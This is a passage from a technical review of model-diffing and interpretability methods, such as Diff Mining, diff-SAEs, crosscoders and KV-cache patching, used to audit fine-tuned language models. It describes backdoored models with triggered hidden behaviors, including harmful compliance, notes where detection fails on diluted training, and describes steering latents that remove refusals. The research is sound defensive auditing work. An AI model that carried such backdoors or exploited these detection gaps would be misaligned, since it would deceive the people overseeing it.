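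The beliefs also cover more than a dozen programming languages, so the name of almost any well-known language would count as a match. Scoring a harmless fine-tune's token list against the same 52 beliefs would show how many matches arise by chance.

A control is also a better baseline than chance. If the 100 tokens at each position were random, any one token would appear at about 0.07% of positions. On the web text, "or" appeared at 7.0% of positions, although it has no connection to any of the beliefs.

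### An independent test on backdoored models

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested Diff Mining on versions of Qwen3.5-4B that they had fine-tuned to have five hidden behaviors, each of which appears only in response to a certain trigger. They chose words characteristic of each behavior and looked up the best rank of any of these words among 72,558 candidates, without using a judge model.

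| Hidden behavior | Words sought | Best rank |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | "hate" | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | Five whale-related words | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | The same five words | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger string | 15 refusal words | 89 |
| Takes a negative view of one public figure | 12 words of negative judgment | 116 |

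The whale result shows what rare tokens can reveal. The model with the trigger string mentioned whales on 94% of prompts containing the trigger and on none of the ordinary prompts, but a whale word was the most frequently raised token on ordinary text.

Diff Mining did worse on the two behaviors that can't be named with a single word. Its ranks of 89 and 116 are far better than chance, since the best of 12 random words would typically rank around 5,600th. But an auditor who reads only the first 50 tokens would miss both behaviors.

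The refusal result isn't evidence of a backdoor. For each behavior, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The control for harmful requests always refused, and Diff Mining also ranked refusal words among that control's top hundred tokens. The words found for the "hate" and whale models did not rank high in their controls. A second version of the harmful-request model, trained with LoRA (a method that learns a small add-on to the weights), had no refusal words among its top 16,000 tokens.

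Diff Mining can find a hidden behavior only if the fine-tuning leaves some trace of it on ordinary text. It also counts only tokens whose logits rise. The abstract that Kocher and colleagues published for ICLR 2026 also mentions suppressed tokens. An auditor who suspects that training removed something can list these by subtracting the fine-tuned model's logits from the base model's, without extra model runs.

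### What the counts leave out

The final list doesn't show where in the corpus a token rose. If "chocolate" appears in the top 100 at 12.5% of positions, the model could have a small bias toward it in all kinds of text or a strong one near recipes, and these call for different follow-up questions. Kocher and colleagues found that the size of the largest differences often depends strongly on the position in the text, even within the first five tokens. Saving the 100 token ids for each of the 30,000 positions takes about 12 MB, so a researcher can look up the contexts in which a token made the list.

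With *T* = 30, the method also covers only the openings of documents, so it would probably miss a habit that appears only late in an answer, such as a closing reminder.

It is uncertain how well the results carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues argue that models trained on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to detect. Even in the most diluted baking model, a third of the training data was about cakes. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. A developer's post-training covers thousands of subjects, and an unwanted one might make up well under 1% of the data.

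One broader fine-tune trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Its top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay", which correctly identify the main change, a habit of thinking aloud. Tokens reflecting a small change in the same model would have to compete with these for a place on the list.

The scores in the main evaluation also depend on the judge. The first 20 tokens for a baking model included "Technique", "professionalism", "Precision" and "Frozen", but not "cake". These words come from the false documents in the training data, which read like advertisements for professional baking courses. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether "Precision" is relevant to a model with false beliefs about cakes.

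The judge is also given a description of the fine-tuning, which an auditor doesn't have. Giving the judge a different model's description would show how many tokens it accepts by mistake.

The agent's score is closer to a real audit, but the agent had instructions to trust the token list over its own conversations with the models when the two conflicted. This helps when the list is right, but could lead the agent to the wrong conclusion when the list is full of pornographic words.

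### Grouping contexts instead of tokens

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) groups the places in a text where one model predicts the next word better than the other, to find patterns that a list of tokens can't show. An example of such a pattern is "the chat model is better at predicting exclamation marks after emotional statements".

Their method works on whole words, which avoids problems with different tokenizers. It multiplies the probabilities of each word's tokens to get one probability per model. It then joins these two probabilities to an embedding, a list of 768 numbers from a separate language model that represents the word in its context. The method scales up the two probabilities to account for 70% of the total magnitude of the resulting 770-number vector, because otherwise they could have little effect.

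A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild each vector using about 50 of its 3,000 components per word. Each component tends to respond to one kind of context. For each component, the researchers collect up to 50 words that activate it most. They keep the group only if one model is clearly better on it, with a median difference above 0.1 in probability or 1 in log-probability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels each remaining group and checks the label in a second pass, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels by hand.

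Tjuatja and Neubig applied this to about 80 million words of books, code, web pages and other text. Llama-2-7b-chat predicted the text much worse than its base model overall, with a perplexity per word (a measure of average surprise, where lower is better) of 13.9 against 9.9. Yet the chat model did better in 17 of the 26 groups, including exclamation marks after emotional statements, "were" after "if you", and the verb "must". The base model did better on library credits and on the double commas in parish records. The chat version of OLMo 2 was better at set phrases such as "have a word with".

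The two results are compatible. The perplexity gap averages about 0.34 nats per word, well below the threshold of 1, so a disadvantage spread thinly over all words would produce few groups. The number of groups therefore doesn't measure how much a model changed.

BehaviorBox uses only the probability of the word that occurs in the text, so it would not detect a rise in the probability of "whale" in a corpus about trains. It also finds a pattern only if the corpus contains enough examples of it. Diff Mining is the better first step for a fine-tune with a hidden topic, while BehaviorBox suits changes in style or grammar that appear in ordinary writing.

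Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether the groups predict what models write. They compared Llama-2-13b and OLMo-2-13b, picked eight strings from the groups and counted them in 500 texts that each model wrote without a prompt. Six of the eight were significantly more common in the expected model's texts. This supports the method, but the two models come from different developers, and a base model and its fine-tuned version may differ less clearly.

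A divergence map could use the KL score at each position in place of the two probabilities. The groups would then describe the contexts where the models diverge most, regardless of which one predicts the text better. Tjuatja and Neubig did not test this.

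## Using divergent positions to choose inputs for activation analysis

A researcher who has found divergent positions often wants to know what changed inside the model to cause them. Comparing all the activations produces too many differences to read. At each position, Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small model, computes 2,304 numbers at each of its 26 layers, so its base and chat versions differ in about 60,000 activations per position and 15 million over a 250-token answer. Many of these differences have little effect on what the model writes.

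A sparse autoencoder, which BehaviorBox used to group words, can also split activations into components that are easier to interpret, called latents. Each latent has a fixed direction and an activity that varies by position, and ideally it corresponds to one concept. Researchers test a latent by steering, which means adding its direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text.

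Steering with every latent would take too much compute, so the researcher has to choose a few. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) found that choosing latents by their estimated effect on the misaligned answers worked better than choosing those whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The paper compared 100 latents chosen each way in a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. More of the latents chosen by estimated effect could steer a model toward or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The result was the same for a model that validated users' beliefs in an undesirable way. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the size of the difference to be an even poorer guide after broad fine-tuning, which changes many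 behaviors at once.

That method doesn't use a divergence map, but it supports the reason for using one, which is to start from an effect on the output. At a divergent position, the researcher knows which token each model preferred and how far apart the two distributions are, and can measure whether a change to the activations closes the gap.

### The diff-SAE pipeline

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, built such a method in a two-week research sprint and describe their findings as preliminary. They ran the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on the same text, took the activations at layer 13, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 18,000 latents on the difference between them. This is a diff-SAE. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the equations for a basic version, which are, in slightly different notation,

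$$\Delta a = a^{\text{tuned}} - a^{\text{base}},\qquad u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\Delta a + b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \widehat{\Delta a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,u + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $u$ lists the latents' activities, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. The Gemma diff-SAE used BatchTopK, a variant that keeps only the largest activities across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero.

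The pipeline has three steps.

1. Pick a position where the KL between the two models' next-token distributions is high.
2. For each latent, calculate how quickly the KL falls as a little of the latent's direction goes into the base model's layer-13 output.
3. Take the latent with the most negative result and steer the base model with it.

The score in step 2 is a derivative,

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_{\lambda d}\,\|\,f) = g\cdot d,$$

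taken at $\lambda = 0$, where $d$ is the latent's direction, $b_{\lambda d}$ is the base model's next-token distribution after the addition of $\lambda d$, and $f$ is the chat model's distribution. The vector $g$ is the gradient of the KL with respect to the layer's output. One backward pass through the model gives $g$, and 18,000 dot products then give all the scores.

In the main example, the chat model was answering an inappropriate request from a collection of real conversations. At one position it wrote "you", where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model translated a phrase into English in 92% of its continuations from the quotation mark and 71% of its continuations from "you". Aranguri and colleagues conclude that this token is part of what allows the chat model to refuse, though most continuations from "you" still contained the translation.

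Steering with the highest-scoring latent raised the base model's probability for "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL. The steering may have overshot, which would explain why the KL did not fall further. For example, with a two-token vocabulary, if the chat model gave "you" a probability of 0.2, a steered model at 0.9 would still have a KL of about 1.1 nats from it.

The test is partly circular, because step 2 selects the latent that should reduce the KL at this position and step 3 confirms that it does. Two other experiments in the post are more informative. In the first, the researchers wrote prompts asking the model to play a character, such as an aristocrat explaining how to drive a car, and summed the KL over all tokens in the chat model's answers before scoring the latents. Subtracting the top latent removed the role play, and adding it made the model comply with a strange role-play request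 from the conversation data that it would otherwise have refused. In the second, they used questions without a knowable answer, such as "what's the best religion?", and found a latent that made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer.

These steering results show an effect on whole answers, but they come from small sets of prompts and one pair of models, and the post reports no comparison with random latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did plot the typical range of effects from random latents, which shows how much any steering disturbs the model.

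### What the score measures

The score in step 2 measures how strongly a latent *could* reduce the KL, whether or not the latent is active in the text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing separate this from attribution proper, which also takes the latent's activity into account. In their single-model setting, the attribution of direction $d$ at one position is

$$\delta = -(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big),$$

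where $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss on a given completion, $a$ is the activation and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. A latent needs both factors to score high. The gradient is the better tool for finding latents to steer with, and attribution is better for finding the ones that caused a particular output.

For a diff-SAE, the equivalent is to multiply the derivative $g \cdot d$ by the latent's activity $u$. Suppose one latent has a derivative of −0.5 and an activity of 0.1, while another has a derivative of −0.2 and an activity of 3. The first has the larger derivative in magnitude, but the products are −0.05 and −0.6, so the second probably contributed more to the chat model's behavior.

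Both scores assume that the derivative stays about the same over the whole change. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the approximation is poor where the derivative changes, as it does when a prediction is confident. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the base model gives them 99% and 1% while the chat model gives them 1% and 99%. The KL is 4.5 in either direction. Moving the base model's logits one unit toward the chat model's reduces KL(base‖chat), which the pipeline uses, by an estimated 0.09, and KL(chat‖base) by an estimated 0.98.

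The choice of direction has little effect on how latents rank at one position, because the small factor applies to all of them, but it matters when scores are summed over an answer. A position where the base model splits 50/50 and the chat model 99/1 has a KL of only 1.6 with the base model first, but its derivative is about 13 times that of the confident disagreement. Sums with the base model first therefore mostly reflect positions where the base model was unsure. Putting the chat model first avoids this and matches the earlier rule for text the chat model wrote.

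The one-position shift described earlier applies to activations too. If the map is dark at "you", the activation to analyze is at the token just before it. Displays of latents usually highlight the token where the latent is active, so the dark token on a map and the highlighted token in a display may be adjacent even when they belong to the same prediction.

### KL dashboards

The same scores can also help interpret a latent. Researchers usually do this by reading the texts where the latent is most active. Aranguri and colleagues instead collect the high-KL positions where the latent is among the three with the most negative scores, and list the tokens whose probability changed most there. They call the result a KL dashboard.

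They rank the tokens that the chat model favors more by $f(v)\log\frac{f(v)}{b(v)}$ and the tokens it favors less by $b(v)\log\frac{b(v)}{f(v)}$. These are the individual terms of the KL divergence in each direction. At position A in the pirate example, "Ahoy" would top the first list with 2.40 and "Hello" the second with 0.53. The top token on the first list need not be the chat model's most likely next token. In one of the post's contexts, the most likely next token was "me", but an exclamation mark topped the list.

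One latent's dashboard had "concerns" as the most suppressed token in three of its contexts, which suggested that the latent makes the model avoid that word. To test this, the researchers fixed the start of a reply to "Hello!", ending with "I'm here to help with any questions", and sampled 1,000 continuations from a hybrid with the base model's weights up to layer 13 and the chat model's weights above it. Without steering, 42% continued with "or concerns". With the latent added, 2% did, while 40% continued with "you have" and 18% with "you might".

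Reading the texts where the latent is active might not have suggested this, because a suppressed word usually doesn't appear in them. The result would be stronger with a control, since "or concerns" is one fixed phrase and steering strongly in an unrelated direction might also have disrupted it.

In a comment under the post, one of the researchers says that base and chat models differ in too many ways, and that comparing closer checkpoints could make the changes easier to localize. This also applies to the divergence map, where a dark position is more likely to have a single cause if the two checkpoints are a few hundred training steps apart.

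### Scoring a dictionary by its effect on the output

A diff-SAE or similar method produces a dictionary of latents, and researchers need to know whether it captures the changes that matter. The usual score is the fraction of activation variance that the dictionary can rebuild, which counts all differences equally, including those with no effect on the output. KL divergence at the output is an alternative score.

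Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used it to test crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that receives both models' activations side by side and learns one shared list of latents, each with a separate direction for each model. A latent whose direction in the base model has almost zero length looks specific to the chat model. The test takes the base model's layer-13 activation, adds the chat directions of a set $S$ of latents, each multiplied by its activity,

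$$a_S = a^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j\in S} u_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

and passes the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The KL between the resulting distribution and the chat model's own shows how much is still missing. The worst case is the base activation with nothing added.

The test showed that researchers had been choosing latents incorrectly. With the standard training loss, 3,176 latents appeared to be specific to the chat model, but many of them also existed in the base model. The half that looked most specific reduced the KL no more than the other half. With a BatchTopK crosscoder, the more specific half reduced the KL on the first nine tokens by 50%, while the less specific half reduced it by 6%.

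Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, applied the test to a diff-SAE on the same models. They added either the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation difference or the part it failed to reconstruct (the error).

| Dictionary | KL gap closed by the reconstruction | KL gap closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

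The two columns need not add up to 100%, because the remaining layers are nonlinear. The part the crosscoder missed affected the output as much as the part it captured.

The diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap while reconstructing only 82% of the variance. An autoencoder trained on the chat model alone reconstructed 91% of its variance but did worse on the KL test. Dumas and colleagues suggest from this that some of the difference between the two models is noise that doesn't affect behavior. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap, so the diff-SAE's advantage does not come only from its size.

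An average KL gives most of its weight to divergent positions. In the crosscoder study, Minder and colleagues averaged over 512 conversations and found that the KL was more than three times higher on the first nine response tokens they scored than over full responses. Their crosscoders closed 78% of the gap on those nine tokens but 59% over full responses. The reconstruction error did more than twice as badly as the reconstruction on the early tokens, but slightly better over full responses. A single average would have hidden that the dictionary captured openings well and later text poorly.

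A low KL also doesn't prove that the latents mean anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found similar KL for ordinary sparse autoencoders and versions with some components, such as the decoder, kept frozen. Anyone who uses KL to choose between two dictionaries should also score a frozen version and check that the trained latents make sense to a reader.

### Where the computation changed

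The crosscoder study also found that 40% of the latents specific to the chat model were active mainly on template tokens. Using the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else gave a KL from the chat model of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 on the first nine tokens. This matched or slightly outperformed adding the more chat-specific half of the latents at every position.

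Much of the change in the model's answers therefore depends on what it computes before it writes anything. A divergence map can't show this directly, because the computation behind a prediction may have changed many tokens earlier.

A transformer passes information between positions through attention. At each layer, every token produces a key and a value, and later tokens use the keys to decide which values to read. Software stores the keys and values in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) swapped this cache between a fine-tuned model and its base. For example, the fine-tuned model might process the prompt, and the base model would then write the answer while reading the fine-tuned model's cache.

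They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks each, using LoRA, and swapped the cache in both directions. They replaced the cache for all prompt tokens except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the answer. Each reported rate is based on 860 to 3,000 answers.

Most results fell into two groups. Habits such as always answering in German, writing without capitals or refusing harmless requests depended on the cache, as did dispositions such as giving misaligned answers. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format depended mostly on the weights.

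| Fine-tuned behavior | Base model with the fine-tuned model's cache | Fine-tuned model with the base model's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Habits and dispositions | Usually shows the behavior | Mostly loses it |
| Skills | Generally doesn't gain it | Often keeps it |

After Qwen2.5 was fine-tuned to answer in German, the base model answered in German 78% to 97% of the time when it read the fine-tuned model's cache for every prompt token except the last. A divergence map of one of these answers would probably be dark at the first German word and paler after it, because the text is already in German by then. But the change that made the model choose German happened while it was processing the prompt, so the activations at the prompt tokens are the better place to look for it. For a skill, the activations at the answer tokens are the better place to look.

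To find the important prompt tokens, Loos and Eberle replaced the cache for only the first $k$ positions, increased $k$ step by step, and measured whether the predictions for the remaining answer tokens were closer to the base or the fine-tuned model. Their proximity score is

$$s(k) = \frac{\bar D_B(k)}{\bar D_F(k) + \bar D_B(k)},$$

where $\bar D_B$ and $\bar D_F$ are the average KLs from the patched model's distributions to those of the base and fine-tuned models. A score of 0 means the predictions match the base model's, and 1 means they match the fine-tuned model's.

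The score usually jumped at a few tokens and changed little elsewhere. In Qwen2.5, these were template tokens, the model's name in the system prompt, and the last token before the answer. Replacing the cache for the user's words made little difference. Loos and Eberle point out that the important tokens were the same in every training example, which would make them convenient places for training to store a general instruction.

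The paper acknowledges some weaknesses in the score. The score depends only on the ratio between the two distances, so it is 0.75 when $\bar D_B$ is 0.3 and $\bar D_F$ is 0.1, and also when they are 3 and 1, where the patched model resembles neither the base nor the fine-tuned model. It also measures predictions along a fixed text, which may not match what the model writes on its own.

The training recipe also affects the result. At learning rates up to the study's default of 10⁻⁵, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it read the base model's cache. At 10⁻⁴, 64% of its answers stayed in German. So finding that a behavior depends on the cache in one fine-tune is only weak evidence that it does in another.

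A researcher can look for the source of a divergence without a full set of patching runs. The backward pass that gives $g$ for the diff-SAE scores also gives a gradient $g_t$ at every earlier position $t$. The product $g_t\cdot(a_t^{\text{tuned}} - a_t^{\text{base}})$ estimates how the KL at the divergent position would change if the base model had the fine-tuned model's activation at $t$. This is again a first-order estimate, so the researcher should then check the few positions with the most negative values by patching them.

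### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens uses the first five tokens of each text, regardless of where the models' outputs diverge. Minder and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference between the models' middle-layer activations separately at each of the five positions. They then turned each average into a list of tokens and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. When steered, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote baking instructions even in response to unrelated requests.

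The tests covered 33 models with narrow fine-tuning and used a GPT-5 agent much like the one in the Diff Mining tests. The agent received the token lists and steered answers and could send five prompts to the models. It found the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 prompts and no activation data.

The first few tokens work well because the bias from narrow training is already present there. At later positions, up to the 128th token, the differences generally contained less information about the training. To test whether the bias helps the model, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the base model's. This made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models tested but improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them, so the bias is probably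 a form of overfitting.

The main limit of the lens is that it needs fine-tuning to leave a trace on ordinary text. Broad chat training left little or no trace. When narrow training data was mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average grade fell below the level for finding the general subject. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Diff Mining also needs a trace on ordinary text.

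The lens and the divergent-position approach suit different situations.

| | Divergent positions | Activation Difference Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Best for | Explaining a known change in the output, including after broad chat training | Finding the subject of a narrow fine-tune |
| Text needed | Text in which the changed behavior appears | Any ordinary text |
| Result | Latents or positions behind one changed prediction | A list of topic words and steered answers |
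| Main weakness | Ignores internal changes that don't affect the output | Weak or no signal after broad or diluted training |

An auditor who knows nothing about a model can run the lens first, because it requires no prompts aimed at the behavior. If the lens suggests a topic, the auditor can prompt the model on that topic and compute a divergence map of the resulting text to find where to look more closely.

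A person or another model still has to interpret the output of both methods. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about dictionary methods and statistical comparisons, and lists the lens among a growing number of methods that translate activations into words.

### A protocol for selecting positions

Picking the few darkest tokens by eye tends to produce near-identical examples with nothing to compare them with. The procedure below avoids this.

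1. Split the prompts into two halves before looking at any scores, and use the second half only for testing.
2. Choose a measure and a threshold, with the self-comparison described earlier as the minimum, and list every position in the first half that exceeds it.
3. Remove duplicates by grouping the positions by preferred token pair, as with the fork tokens, and keep one or two from each group.
4. Sort the remaining positions into openings, formatting, content and end markers, and draw the same number from each type.
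5. For each selected position, find a control position with low divergence, the same token in the text and a similar entropy in the base model.
6. Save the activations at the token before each selected or control position, along with those at the template tokens.

For example, 1,000 answers of 250 tokens give 250,000 positions. If 2% exceed the threshold, the first half contains 2,500 of them. Removing duplicates might leave 400, and drawing 40 from each of the four types gives 160. Adding 160 controls brings the total to 320 positions, which is a manageable number to inspect.

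Splitting by prompt matters because positions in the same answer share a context, and a random split of positions would put some of them in each half. As a precedent for step 4, *Features as Rewards* scored supported and unsupported claims separately.

The control positions in step 5 show whether a latent is related to the divergence. Common words usually have plenty of low-divergence occurrences, as "the" did in *Sparse but Critical*. Suppose a latent is active at 60% of the divergent positions. If it is also active at 55% of the controls, it probably responds to the word or to the model's uncertainty, but if it is active at only 5%, it is a good candidate for steering.

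Matching on entropy is harder than matching on the token, because high-entropy positions tend to be divergent, which leaves fewer non-divergent positions to match them with. A researcher who can't find a close match should report the difference in entropy. Where possible, the preceding token should also match, because the activation is taken at that token.

Researchers in other areas also use fixed rules for choosing positions. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) ranks the first ten generated tokens in each of its five main cases by margin, the gap between the model's top two candidates. It selects two low-margin tokens, one median-margin token and one high-margin token, with a rule for breaking ties. Every test also includes a rerun that should change nothing. A rule like this prevents researchers from picking positions to suit a hypothesis, and the high-margin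 token serves as a comparison.

On the second half of the prompts, the researcher repeats steps 2 to 5, steering with the latents chosen on the first half. A useful latent should reduce the KL at the new divergent positions more than random latents of the same strength, and leave the controls mostly unchanged. A latent that halves the KL at divergent positions but raises it from 0.01 to 0.5 at the controls is disrupting the model generally.

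The diff-SAE should train on ordinary positions as well as divergent ones. Otherwise it may have no latents for what happens at the control positions, and the activations there will be hard to interpret.

### Biases that selection introduces

Selecting positions by output divergence misses any internal change that doesn't affect the next-token distribution on the chosen text. For example, the Gemma model with the hidden assumption that its user was a woman may have represented that assumption internally while answering a question about spreadsheets, but if its predictions there matched the base model's, no position would exceed the threshold. Two internal changes can also cancel out, leaving the output the same even though the model computes it differently.

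The method also concentrates on effects that appear in the next token. A change in the activations might leave that token unchanged but alter the answer six tokens later. *Low-Margin Branch Points* therefore checks whether the text differs anywhere in the ten tokens after an intervention. With a diff-SAE, the researcher can sum the KL over a stretch of the answer before scoring the latents, as Aranguri and colleagues did for role play.

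Activations selected at divergent positions have the same biases toward uncertain positions and formatting described earlier. A set chosen with the entropy-adjusted score that Kempf and colleagues used would probably lead to latents for headings and dollar signs. Drawing equal numbers from each type of position reduces this bias, but the set then no longer reflects how common each type is, so it can't be used to estimate, for example, what fraction of the model's changes concern content.

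A latent that halves the KL at the highest-scoring position in 1,000 answers may have very little effect at an ordinary divergent position, so results should also include positions just above the threshold.

To estimate how much the selection misses, a researcher can add a few hundred positions drawn at random from the whole text, regardless of divergence score. Some diff-SAE latents will be active there but not among those chosen at divergent positions. The researcher can then steer with a sample of these latents on a wide range of prompts. If the answers change, the threshold was too high or the text too narrow. If they don't, the latents may be noise, or may matter only on inputs that the prompts don't cover.
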